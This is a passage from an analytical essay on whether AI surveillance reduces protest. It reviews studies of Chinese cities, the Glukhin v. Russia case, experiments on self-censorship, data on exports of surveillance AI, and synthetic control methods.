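100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10

If tracking makes workers act on 80 percent of the alerts, they prevent 20 protests. If better software detects every planned protest but workers still act on only 40 percent of the alerts, they also prevent 20. With both improvements they prevent 40, a gain of 30, compared with 20 for the two separate gains combined. In this calculation, software prevents no protests if nobody responds to its alerts. Tracking can still work without software, because workers also hear about planned protests from neighbours.

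Estimates that ignore worker tracking may give the software credit for it. If β is the true effect of the software, θ the true effect of tracking, and g how much more common tracking is in cities with the software, a regression that leaves out tracking gives

estimated effect of software = β + gθ

Suppose that software prevents 1 protest a year, tracking prevents 3, and tracking is 50 percentage points more common in cities with the software. An estimate of the software's effect that leaves out tracking is −1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −2.5 protests a year, two and a half times the true effect.

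The weather-shock estimate may partly reflect the effect of platforms that monitor grid workers. Some of the contracts that Beraja and colleagues counted as public security may have paid for these platforms, and cities that bought them from other firms may also have bought more police AI.

Zhang's dataset records both layers, so it can in principle separate their effects. But where a city buys a "smart platform" that handles camera alerts and worker patrols under one contract, the dataset cannot show which function had an effect.

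### Agents, cameras and complaints

In *Under Watchful Eyes*, the political scientist Zhaowen Guo (2024) directly compares cameras with the human "agents" who patrol Chinese neighbourhoods in red armbands or vests. They include grid workers, auxiliaries who patrol with the police, and officers who visit former prisoners and people who have taken part in protests. Most are not formal government employees, and their pay and job security depend on their performance.

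Guo used interviews to reconstruct the monthly scoring system that many neighbourhoods use for agents. An agent starts with ten points and loses one point each for failing to visit people on the watch list, update population data or keep patrol records. An agent who fails to settle a complaint before it turns into collective action loses two to five points. One agent summed up the job as keeping minor issues local and stopping any conflict from reaching higher authorities.

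Guo's statistical analysis found that agents and cameras both reduce the number of protests. A greater presence of agents also made complaints significantly less likely to escalate into unrest, but more cameras did not. Guo's explanation is that agents, unlike cameras, can promise attention to some discontented residents and warn others about the consequences of going further.

These results fit together only if cameras reduce protest by another route. Suppose that residents make 100 complaints a year, 10 percent of which escalate into protests, and that 5 more protests involve people who never complained:

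100 × 0.10 + 5 = 15

If agents cut the share of complaints that escalate into protests from 10 to 7 percent, the total number of protests falls to 12. Cameras don't change that share, so they can bring the total down to 12 only by reducing the other protests from 5 to 2 or by discouraging people from complaining.

A significant result for agents and an insignificant one for cameras do not prove that the two effects differ. The placebo test with AI bought by hospitals and schools has the same problem. The scoring system also gives agents a strong reason to conceal failures, since they can lose half a month's points over one escalated complaint. If the records of complaints and unrest pass through the agents or their supervisors, places with more agents could appear calmer than they are. GPS tracking would not solve this, because it records where agents went but not whether their reports were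 honest.

The essay gives the direction of these effects but not their sizes. Guo's dissertation, which contains the analysis, is closed to readers outside the University of Washington until September 2029. Guo's CV lists the resulting article, *Beyond Digital Dystopia*, as under revision for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Cameras | Recognition software | Officials |
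|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | No clear effect | Weaker response of unrest to weather | Police recruitment does not explain the result |
| *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* | Fewer protests within 200 metres, no reliable effect on the city | Fewer protests, most where cameras are dense | Not reported |
| Zhang's two-layer study | Not reported separately | Each layer can reduce protest | Fewer protests where cities track grid workers |
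| Guo | Fewer protests, no effect on escalation | Not reported separately | Fewer protests and less escalation |

None of the four studies finds that surveillance increases protest, and the two that examine workers closely find that workers matter. The studies disagree mainly about cameras. Guo's analysis finds that cameras reduce protest, while the other two studies that measured them find no reliable city-level effect.

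The studies' protest data differ enormously, which could explain their different results. Zhang and Pan's Weibo dataset, CASM-China, and the street-view study both contain 136,330 protests, so they very probably use the same data. Zhang, Lu and Bai, in *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media*, describe the dataset as running from 2010 to mid-2017. That implies about 18,000 protests a year, compared with roughly 330 in GDELT. A widely cited estimate puts the number of "mass incidents", the official term for protests and similar disturbances, at 180,000 for 2010. By that estimate, the Weibo data include about a tenth of all incidents and GDELT about one in five hundred.

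The two records also contain different kinds of protest. Zhang and Pan found that the Weibo data include relatively more rural protests about land than other datasets do. Zhang and colleagues found that news organisations' accounts avoided protests aimed at the government and favoured those by disadvantaged groups. If cameras mainly deter people from gathering outside government offices, a news-based record could miss the effect because it contains few such protests.

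That would explain why Beraja and colleagues found no effect of cameras, but not why the street-view researchers found none for whole cities, since the Weibo data include protests against the government. Displacement over a few hundred metres is no better an explanation, because few protests would cross a city or county boundary. Bundling is a more likely reason. If Guo's camera counts do not separate cities with recognition software from those without it, the estimated effect of cameras will include the effect of the software installed with them. The street-view researchers estimated the two effects separately and found no reliable effect of cameras on a city's total. That result is compatible with a modest reduction, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

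The agreement about recognition software is stronger evidence because it holds across such different records. An error peculiar to GDELT, such as counting a film review as a riot, would not affect the Weibo data. But if the software frightened witnesses into silence, both sources would record fewer protests even if the actual number had not changed. The Weibo data may be more affected, because the people who post are often the protesters themselves. They also end in mid-2017, when many police forces had only begun to buy the software. Big cities probably bought it early, and if their residents also left Weibo for other platforms sooner than people elsewhere, recorded protests there would have fallen even if the actual number had not.

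The result for individual streets depends on how precisely the researchers could locate each protest. Zhang and colleagues describe locations in CASM-China down to the county, but a study of 200-metre bands needs much finer ones. Posts that name a square or a factory could supply them. If the researchers used the phone location attached to a post, they may have measured where people posted rather than where they protested. For example, if someone filmed a march under a camera and walked 300 metres before uploading the video, the data would place the protest 300 metres from where it happened.

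The street-view and two-layer studies may not be independent either. Brown University's staff profile *Han Zhang* describes datasets of protests from social media and of camera density from street-view images, the same two kinds of data that the conference paper uses. If the studies share protest data, an error in those data could produce both results.

Sorting the protests by type would better indicate which part of the bundle matters. Software that identifies organisers should mainly reduce planned protests, and have little effect on a crowd that forms within an hour of a factory closing its gates. Agents who settle complaints should mainly reduce protests that grow out of long local disputes. Cameras should affect both planned and spontaneous protests, but only where people can see them. Researchers could test these predictions with the original Weibo posts, which often describe the grievance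 and how people gathered.

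## Evidence about individuals: documented cases and experiments

The studies of cities and streets count protests, so they cannot explain why a particular person ended up in a police station or stayed home. Court files may show how police found one protester, and experiments can measure how individuals react when they learn that someone is watching them.

### One arrest and the number of arrests

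Suppose a police file records that software matched a protester's face and that officers then arrested the protester. The match led to the arrest, but police might have found the same person in another way. Suppose also that 100 people protest, and that police would make these arrests with and without facial recognition:

| How police identify the person | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
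| Face match | 20 | 0 |
| Informers, social media and other means | 10 | 25 |
| Total arrests | 30 | 25 |

Twenty files contain a match that led to an arrest, but the software adds only five arrests, because without it officers would have put more work into informers and social media.

An average effect also does not show whether the software caused a particular person's arrest. Suppose police arrest 30 people with the software and would have arrested 25 without it. If the 30 include everyone police would have arrested anyway, the software caused 5 of the arrests. If the 30 are entirely different people, it caused all 30. The average effect is five extra arrests in both cases, so it is compatible with the software having caused any number from 5 to 30. To decide about one person, a researcher has to work out what police would have done about that person without the software.

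### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) documents one arrest in unusual detail. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom prosecutors had charged over peaceful protests. Russian law allowed people to demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities unless they used a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the police decided that the cardboard figure was one.

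| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 August | Glukhin demonstrates |
| 24 August | Police monitoring the internet find photographs of him; they also save images from a public Telegram channel |
| 26 August | Police report that they have identified him and found his home address |
| 30 August, about 10 a.m. | Officers go to his home while he is out |
| 30 August, about 11 a.m. | Police arrest him at an underground station |
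| 23 September | A Moscow court fines him 20,000 roubles, about €283 |

Glukhin gave the times for 30 August and said that officers told him the underground's facial recognition cameras had identified him. No official document in the case confirms this. Russian law did not require police to record their use of the software, and their report of 26 August did not explain how they had identified him.

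The judges therefore had to infer what had happened. The images contained nothing that identified Glukhin, yet police had his name within two days. The Russian government offered no other explanation and did not answer when the judges asked directly about facial recognition. It also cited a decree that required cameras in the underground to detect "target persons", which the judges read as an implicit admission. They accepted that police had used the software to identify Glukhin from the Telegram images and then to find him in the underground.

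A court can reasonably hold a government's silence against it, but that silence is weaker evidence of cause, because police may have had another way to identify Glukhin that they did not want to disclose. Later accounts can also differ from the court's findings. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, that the subway's surveillance system identified Glukhin, whereas the judges concluded that police had identified him from Telegram and used the cameras to find him.

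Whether police needed the software to catch him depends on the step, but it may well have been decisive in identifying him. They had a video of an unknown man in a city of millions, so without software they would have needed someone who recognised him. An informer or another supporter of Kotov might have done so, but that could have taken weeks or failed.

It probably mattered much less to the arrest. Police had known his address for four days and had visited it an hour earlier, so they would presumably have come back. According to a report quoted in the judgment, police now have a year to bring charges for the most common protest offence. The live cameras probably brought the arrest forward by hours or days. The government said that Glukhin was not on any list of wanted persons. If so, a live system would not have flagged him unless police had added his photograph to some other list.

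The judges found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. They also wrote that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect". They did not need evidence that anyone had stayed at home because of it, and the case contains none. The software helped police punish Glukhin for his demonstration but did not prevent it.

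### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* describes reports that Moscow police have since used the software to arrest people who might be on their way to a demonstration. Such an arrest is harder to assess than Glukhin's, because nobody knows whether the person would have joined the protest.

In June and July 2026, tens of thousands of Indian students protested in Delhi after someone leaked the national entrance exam for medical schools. Inzamam and Kar (2026), who reported from the site in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, describe AI-enabled street cameras, drones, a permanent surveillance tower and a police van with eight cameras that compared faces with police databases in real time. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told them he had seen police detain students at a metro station after recognising them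 from footage.

This is good evidence that police had the equipment at the protest, some evidence that they used recordings to find people, and weak evidence that facial recognition led to the detentions. Tharien says police recognised the students by their bags or the style of their masks, which officers can do by eye. Police also used tear gas, pellet guns and electric shock devices, so a student who stopped coming may have feared those more than the cameras. The protests lasted for weeks under heavy surveillance, but they might have been larger without it.

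Protesters often have to guess how police learned something. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) covers people in Uganda who oppose an oil pipeline, all of whom assumed that they were under extensive surveillance. One interviewee suspected phone tapping because the authorities often knew protesters' plans in advance, and had changed phones three times after hearing a strange noise on the line. Police could also have learned the plans from an informer, and the noise may have been only a bad connection. Believing that they are being watched may stop people from organising, whether or not the belief is correct.

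Collections of cases do not solve these problems. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) has a chapter on facial recognition, including its use at protests, with examples from Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the United Kingdom. The chapter presents these as examples of authoritarian use, so they cannot show how common such use is. Park's *Nervous about Trump's protest surveillance?* (2025) lists American cases from nineteenth-century informers to the drones that filmed the 2025 "No Kings" protests. Park points out that the list includes only surveillance that has become public.

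A count of documented arrests doesn't show how often scanning leads to arrest unless we also know how many people police scanned and what share of arrests became public. Suppose campaigners document 40 arrests of protesters after a face match. That is 4 percent of the protesters scanned if police scanned 1,000, but 0.01 percent if they scanned 400,000. If only one arrest in ten becomes public, both figures are ten times too low. A rising total may also reflect only better reporting, as with the counts of adopting countries.

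Even an accurate rate would not measure a causal effect, for the reason given in the first example. Collections of documented cases also omit people who stayed at home, because nobody documents them. Estimating how often surveillance keeps people away from protests therefore requires a comparison.

### An experiment at two Chinese universities

Researchers can make that comparison by randomly deciding who learns about surveillance, so that the groups differ only by chance. Xu, in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, did this with 539 students at two universities in northern and western China in March 2019. Xu's team handed out paper questionnaires in dining halls and on campus roads, because an online survey might have made students more cautious and exposed the study to censorship.

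Every student read about a university that moved students from a new dormitory to an old one in poor condition and refused to refund the difference in price. The students in the story discussed complaining to the Ministry of Education. According to the story, the complaint was more likely to succeed if more students took part, and those who did risked interrogation and a demerit on their record.

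Xu then assigned each student to one of three versions. In one, the university used informers among the students. In another, it monitored students online without informers. In the control version, the university did not know who took part. About two thirds of the students answered the main questions both before and after reading about surveillance, and Xu's main estimates compare the changes in their answers:

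| Outcome | Average | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to join the complaint (1 to 4) | 2.3 | Negative, not significant | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of other students who would join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Trust in other students (0 to 10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | Negative, not significant |

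A fall of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 students moving one step down the four-point scale. The effect of informers on willingness becomes significant in a model designed for ranked answers, so the evidence for it depends on the method. Digital surveillance also made students less willing to complain online but hardly changed what they would tell other students in person.

Xu concludes that digital surveillance deters protest without causing as much distrust or resentment as informers do, which might help explain why it has spread so quickly. The evidence for the difference in trust and approval is stronger than the evidence about protest.

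The "protest" was an online complaint to a ministry, so digital monitoring was an obvious threat, while informers might never notice who had signed. Xu accepts that this may explain the weaker result for informers. The digital version concerned online monitoring, so the experiment did not test cameras or facial recognition.

The comparison is also more extreme than most real changes. Students in the control group learned that the university did not know who took part. A city that buys new software usually has informers and cameras already, so its residents' risk rises only slightly.

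The students who answered twice may also have guessed what Xu expected and changed their answers to fit. To check, Xu had the remaining third answer only after reading about surveillance. Their willingness to protest did not differ significantly from that of the students who answered twice. But this check was too small to be reassuring. The digital groups had 126 and 61 students, and willingness has a standard deviation of about 1, so the margin of error for the difference is

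1.96 × √(1/126 + 1/61) = 0.31

Guessing could therefore have produced the whole effect of 0.28 without the check detecting it. The two digital groups did differ significantly in their beliefs about others.

In Xu's statistical analysis, surveillance reduced willingness to protest mainly by making students expect fewer others to join, and hardly at all by reducing trust. But Xu could randomly assign surveillance, not beliefs. Students who became frightened may have assumed that others felt the same, in which case their own fear would explain both their reluctance to protest and their expectation that fewer others would join.

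#### The Tianjin explosions

Xu also looked for the effect outside the experiment. On 12 August 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online censorship rose about tenfold. Xu used a national survey under way at the time to compare internet users interviewed just before the explosions with those interviewed just after. The later group was less likely to think that the law protected the right to criticise the government, and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. The change was larger in provinces where more counties had piloted the Golden Shield Project's street cameras.

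The comparison uses a much broader sample, but it measures opinions about rights rather than participation. The disaster may also have changed those opinions directly, since people were angry about corruption and a poor emergency response. Xu attributes a fall in support for the government over the same weeks to the explosions, so it is hard to be sure that the other changes came from surveillance.

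### Experiments on speech

The evidence is better for speech than for protest, because researchers can observe people deciding whether to speak. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the government crushed mass protests. Before answering questions about politics, some respondents read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, others read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither.

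The reminder caused a 3.3-percentage-point drop in the share of sensitive questions that people answered. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which topics are dangerous. Assuring people of their privacy had no detectable effect.

Skipping a question is real behaviour rather than a statement about what someone would do. The effect is small, but a paragraph of text is a much weaker reminder than a street camera or a friend's arrest. The effect may also understate how much surveillance affects speech, because people who already expected the government to read their answers had less reason to react.

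Experiments in democracies have found similar effects. In an experiment with a representative sample, Festic, Büchi and colleagues found that digital surveillance caused people to censor themselves, with no sign that the effect differed between social groups. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* cites an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, in which awareness of surveillance made Americans with minority opinions less willing to express them online. These results are about speech, which people can often give up without losing much, so someone with a strong grievance may skip a survey question and still join a march.

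People also changed what they read after learning about surveillance. In June 2013 the press revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study that found an immediate fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics. The main change that month was that the public learned of the surveillance, so the fall is evidence that awareness alone can deter people. This was not a randomized experiment, however, and other news may also have affected readers.

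Interviews with protesters can capture reactions to surveillance that a yes-or-no question would miss. For *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?*, Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) observed Extinction Rebellion demonstrations in The Hague and interviewed activists and police. Some people became extremely cautious, while others became extremely open about everything they did. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) similarly argues that surveillance has changed how people protest but has not ended protest, as people find ways to shield themselves. However, interviews at protests miss people whom surveillance kept away.

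### From a stated intention to a march

None of these experiments measured whether surveillance kept anyone away from a protest. Xu's comes closest, but it measured what students said they would do. Suppose 40 of 100 students say they would join a protest, but only 15 of them really would. Surveillance then changes 10 answers from yes to no. Turnout stays at 15 if none of those 10 students would have joined, and falls to 5 if all of them would have.

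Fear can also change survey answers without changing intentions. Suppose surveillance reduces the number of students who would join a protest from 40 to 35, and 5 of those 35 now hide their intention. A researcher would count 30 and report a fall of 10, twice the true effect. The same kind of differential measurement error affects protest counts. Karpa's results show that reminders of surveillance make people conceal their views in surveys. Paper questionnaires may reduce this problem but not remove it.

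Xu argues that if surveillance deters students, who are especially active in protests, it should deter other people even more. This does not follow, because people who would never protest cannot become less willing to, so the average effect across the population could be smaller. Workers who have not been paid for months may also have less to lose than a student who fears a demerit.

Large online samples in China are not representative either. Guo and Kostka's sample of 4,507 people in *Knowing is Disturbing* matched the population fairly well on age and gender. But 25 percent were members of the Communist Party, compared with 7 percent nationally, and 8 percent lived in rural areas, compared with 36 percent nationally.

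#### Watching what others do

Whether someone protests also depends on what they expect others to do. A larger crowd may be safer and more likely to succeed, so people may join because others do. But if enough people are already going, someone who supports the cause may stay home.

*Free-Riding for Future* (2021), a field experiment on a climate strike on 20 September 2019, found that people who expected a higher turnout were less likely to take part. Participants first said whether they intended to go and how many others they thought would attend. The researchers then tried to change their estimates of turnout and asked for them again. After the strike, participants reported whether they had gone.

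This difference matters a great deal for the effect of surveillance. Let d be the fall in turnout that fear alone would cause, and let b be the change in turnout for each point by which people expect turnout to change. Once expectations match what happens, the total change ΔT satisfies

ΔT = −d + bΔT

so that

ΔT = −d / (1 − b)

Suppose fear alone would reduce turnout by 10 points. If each person who drops out discourages others and b is 0.5, turnout falls by 20 points. If people make up for each other's absence and b is −0.5, it falls by 6.7 points.

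Xu's students may be closer to the first case, since they had read that more participants would improve their chances. Protests in a dictatorship may also be closer to it than climate strikes are, because larger crowds protect people from arrest. But each student answered once and alone, so the experiment captured only a first guess about what others would do, before anyone could see who had turned up.

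*Persistent Political Engagement* describes a field experiment on protest and social interactions among students in Hong Kong. The experiment used random assignment because people otherwise choose their own friends and political activities. A comparable study of surveillance would need to vary what whole groups of friends know about it, because one person who learns about it alone cannot change what the group does.

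### Support for surveillance is a different question

Many experiments measure whether people approve of surveillance, and writers sometimes cite them as evidence about protest. In experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) found that people became less supportive of digital government systems when they learned how a government might misuse them (*Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*). Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that about 41 percent of the Americans they told that a system could track protesters still approved of it. Approval was 33 percent among people under 30 and 51 percent among those aged 60 or over.

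*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two online experiments in China, each with more than 1,000 people. Respondents who read that the state uses surveillance to monitor everyone and to repress dissidents became less willing to accept it, especially when it involved their smartphones. Chen and Zhan describe this as resistance and suggest that intrusive surveillance may backfire.

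Lower approval of surveillance does not mean more protest, because someone who learns that the police track dissidents may dislike surveillance more and also become more afraid to march. Surveillance can also deter people who approve of it, such as a person who welcomes street cameras out of concern about crime but avoids demonstrations because of the cameras.

### Can surveillance provoke protest?

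Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance can provoke the unrest it is meant to prevent. A system that labels people as risky needs a threshold, and police will harass and anger many innocent people if it is too low or miss real opponents if it is too high. They argue that governments therefore swing between tightening and loosening their controls, and that better software cannot remove the choice between the two errors.

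If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will probably find all ten. It will also flag 1 percent of the others, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns the mass screening of people whom police have no reason to suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when police already have a suspect. Better software would also reduce the harm. With an error rate of 0.01 percent, the system would flag far fewer innocent people, about 100, though that is still ten for every real threat. Knowing the number of errors is also not enough to predict how many people would protest because of them.

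Anastasopoulos and Lian rely on examples for that. During the pandemic, Chinese health codes determined who could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns with blank sheets of paper, and the government soon abandoned most of its restrictions. In Iran, cameras that detected women without a hijab did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent an uprising across all 31 provinces in January 2026.

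The Iranian case suggests that cameras could not prevent a mass uprising, but not that they helped cause it. In Henan, officials reportedly chose their targets deliberately, so the red codes were an abuse of power rather than a statistical error. The Chinese protests of November 2022 are the best evidence of backlash, because people were angry about controls the codes helped enforce. But people might have protested against the same lockdowns if guards had enforced them with paper passes. Anastasopoulos and Lian do not estimate how many protests surveillance caused, and they chose cases in which people protested.

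Stronger evidence of backlash comes from a period before AI. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used secret police records from Communist Poland and an instrumental variable to study the effect of secret police officers on local resistance. Communities with officers were more likely to organise protests but engaged in less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski published a correction in 2024 acknowledging three errors. The result also concerns human officers, and in Xu's experiment informers caused much more distrust and disapproval than digital monitoring. If resentment drives the backlash, facial recognition may provoke less of it.

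Backlash also depends on whether bystanders sympathise with the people police target. In a survey experiment in Russia, Tertytchnaya found that protesters attracted less public support when the authorities had refused to authorise their demonstration. The experiment did not involve AI, but it shows that preventive repression can turn the public against protesters instead of the government.

The city-level estimates for China include any local backlash, because they count all recorded protests, including any that surveillance provoked. If they correctly show that protest falls where police buy recognition software, deterrence and interception outweighed local backlash in those years. But they could miss a backlash that builds up for years and then breaks out in many cities at once. Their protest data end before November 2022, and quarter fixed effects would remove much of a nationwide wave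 even if the data included it.

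## Surveillance exports and comparisons between countries

Most estimates so far come from China, but much of the concern about AI surveillance is that other governments will adopt it too. Two studies examine the use of Chinese technology abroad. Beraja and colleagues examine which countries import surveillance AI and when, while Carter and Carter estimate how governments behave after receiving equipment from Huawei.

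### How the trade data were built

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so Beraja and colleagues assembled their data from public announcements. They began with the roughly 1,300 sources behind the Carnegie index. A program collected each text, and language software picked out the exporter, the importer, the year and the company. Research assistants then checked whether each source described an actual sale and confirmed 313.

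Next, the researchers searched the websites of every company in the Carnegie sources, along with news about them. They found 15,351 documents, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. Because the Carnegie sources might favour companies that critics of surveillance write about, the team repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final data contain 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215. China's lead was proportionally larger in smart-city systems, where it had 158 deals and Germany, the next largest exporter, had 124.

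Few of the recorded deals should be false, because a person checked each one, but some are missing. The researchers read all 206 documents about Google that the software had rejected, and 2 of them did describe a deal. If the software made this mistake at the same rate in the roughly 14,000 other rejected documents, it missed about 140 deals, a tenth of the number found. This test cannot detect sales that nobody announced. American companies may be quieter than Chinese ones about selling to autocrats, which would exaggerate China's share. Beraja and colleagues reply that American firms have publicised such sales, for example to Kuwait, and that their results barely change when they exclude the United States.

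The deals also vary widely. They include a Huawei "safe city" in Laos, security equipment from the German company Bosch for a bridge in southern China, and sales between private companies. The researchers know the price of only about 5 percent of them, so a small order counts as much as a national system.

The average country among the 100 largest economies imported as follows:

| Deals per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
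|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies import more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies do. Beraja and colleagues describe autocracies and weak democracies as more likely to import it relative to their wealth and their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. By that standard, China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. American exports show no such difference.

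### Imports in years of unrest

The researchers then compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years. One standard deviation more unrest was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a deal with China in the same year (standard error 4). Allowing each country its own trend raised the estimate to 9 points (standard error 5). The lower estimate is not significant at the 5 percent level, and the higher one only just is. The increase is still large relative to the baseline, since these countries averaged 2.2 Chinese deals in 14 years and so signed one in at most 16 percent of years.

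Imports were no higher in the years before or after the unrest. Imports of American AI and of other advanced Chinese technology did not rise with unrest either. Purchases of Chinese weapons did rise, which suggests that governments under pressure were buying several tools of control at once.

This estimates the effect of unrest on imports. It does not measure whether the imported systems later reduced unrest. The causal interpretation is also uncertain because the data are annual, so a government that signed a contract in March and faced riots in October looks the same as one that bought in response to riots. An election could also lead to both protests and new public contracts in the same year, and the absence of an earlier trend would not rule that out.

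"Unrest" is also broader here than in the Chinese study. It covers 12 of GDELT's 20 main event categories, including disapproval, investigations and mass violence, for a total of 18.4 million events. A government at war would therefore count as facing a great deal of unrest, though its reasons for buying cameras may have little to do with protesters.

### Imports and weaker elections

Beraja and colleagues also compared 46 autocracies and weak democracies over a longer period, from 2005–2007 to about 2020. They measured the change in an index of election quality, which covers such things as harassment of the opposition and media bias. The index fell more in countries that imported more Chinese AI in years of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 (standard error 0.21), close to the index's standard deviation across such countries.

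The researchers do not claim that this correlation is causal, and their results for American exports support that caution. Imports from the United States are associated with a decline of 0.67, though with a standard error of 0.36. If Chinese technology were especially likely to erode institutions, American technology should not be associated with a similar decline.

Beraja and colleagues also report that 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. With only six transitions, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. They wrote in a 2023 abstract that China's exports "can enhance and beget more autocracies abroad", but dropped that sentence from the 2025 abstract. The paper is still a working paper, and the CV of co-author Kao (2025) lists it as invited for resubmission to the *American Economic Review*.

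### Huawei's projects and the four outcomes

Carter and Carter study the opposite direction, how technology affects repression. They use records from AidData, a US research lab that tracks Chinese development finance. The records list 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. The median transfer was $1.2 million, slightly more than the value of a 2014 project that gave Kampala, the Ugandan capital, 20 cameras at 10 points. Indonesia received the most, $391 million, mostly as a loan to a state telecoms company.

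The outcomes are four ratings from Varieties of Democracy, which asks experts on each country to score it every year. The experts judge how often the government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors politics on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for posting political content online. The ratings are expert judgments, not counts of blocked sites or arrests.

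Countries that received Huawei projects were more populous and poorer than others, and already had closer ties to Beijing. Carter and Carter found no sign that regime type or recent coup attempts predicted which countries received them. Reverse causation is therefore somewhat less of a worry here than in the trade in surveillance AI, which follows unrest. But coup attempts are a poor measure of protest, and a government can fear unrest without facing a coup.

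### How generalized synthetic control works

Because recipients differ from other countries, Carter and Carter did not want to assume parallel trends. They used generalized synthetic control, which Yiqing Xu developed in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method* (2017) for cases where that assumption is likely to fail. (This is not the Xu who studied the Golden Shield.) The method uses patterns shared by treated and untreated countries to predict what would have happened in each treated country without treatment.

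Suppose that smartphones are spreading, and that governments respond by shutting down the internet more often. Some react more strongly than others. The table gives days of shutdown per year, and country C receives a Huawei project at the start of year 4:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (no project) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Country B (no project) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
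| Country C (project in year 4) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

Between years 3 and 4, shutdowns rise by 8 days in C and by an average of 5 days in A and B, so difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of 3 days. The parallel trends assumption fails because C was already reacting more strongly than the average of A and B.

Generalized synthetic control proceeds in four steps:

1. It uses only the untreated countries to find the shared pattern. Compared with year 1, country A has risen by 0, 1, 2 and 4 days, and B by exactly four times as much. The pattern is 0, 1, 2, 4, and the sensitivities are 1 for A and 4 for B.
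2. It uses the treated country's years before the project to estimate its sensitivity. C went from 3 to 6 to 9, so it rose three days for each step in the pattern, and its sensitivity is 3.
3. It predicts C without the project. In year 4 this is 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 days.
4. It subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome, 17 − 15 = 2 days, and averages such differences over all treated countries and years.

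Extending C's own straight line would have given 12 days and an effect of 5, because only the untreated countries reveal that the pattern sped up in year 4. In general notation, a country's outcome without the deployment is

Y₀ = αᵢ + ξₜ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

where fₜ is the shared pattern and λᵢ is the country's sensitivity to it. If every country has the same λ, the term λᵢfₜ is part of the common time effect, and the model becomes difference-in-differences. Real data contain several patterns and a lot of noise. Yiqing Xu's procedure chooses the number of patterns by hiding some pre-treatment observations and checking which number predicts them best. Researchers can also include measured characteristics such as GDP, whose effects, as *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) explains, the method estimates by ordinary regression.

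Carter and Carter used a variant called matrix completion, from *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (Athey, Bayati and colleagues, 2017). The method treats the data as a table of countries and years, leaves the treated cells blank, and fills them in using patterns that fit the other cells, with a penalty like LASSO's to keep those patterns simple.

#### What the method still assumes

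The method allows treated countries to react differently to shocks that affect everyone, but it cannot account for a shock that affects only one country. If C appointed a harsher interior minister in year 4, and that minister added 2 days of shutdowns, the calculation above would count those days as an effect of Huawei's project. The method also requires the same patterns to hold before and after the project.

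Past outcomes must not influence the deployment either, as Liu, Wang and Xu (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference*. If a government buys Huawei equipment because recent shutdowns caused it trouble, the estimate is biased for the same reasons as estimates from Chinese cities that bought AI after unrest.

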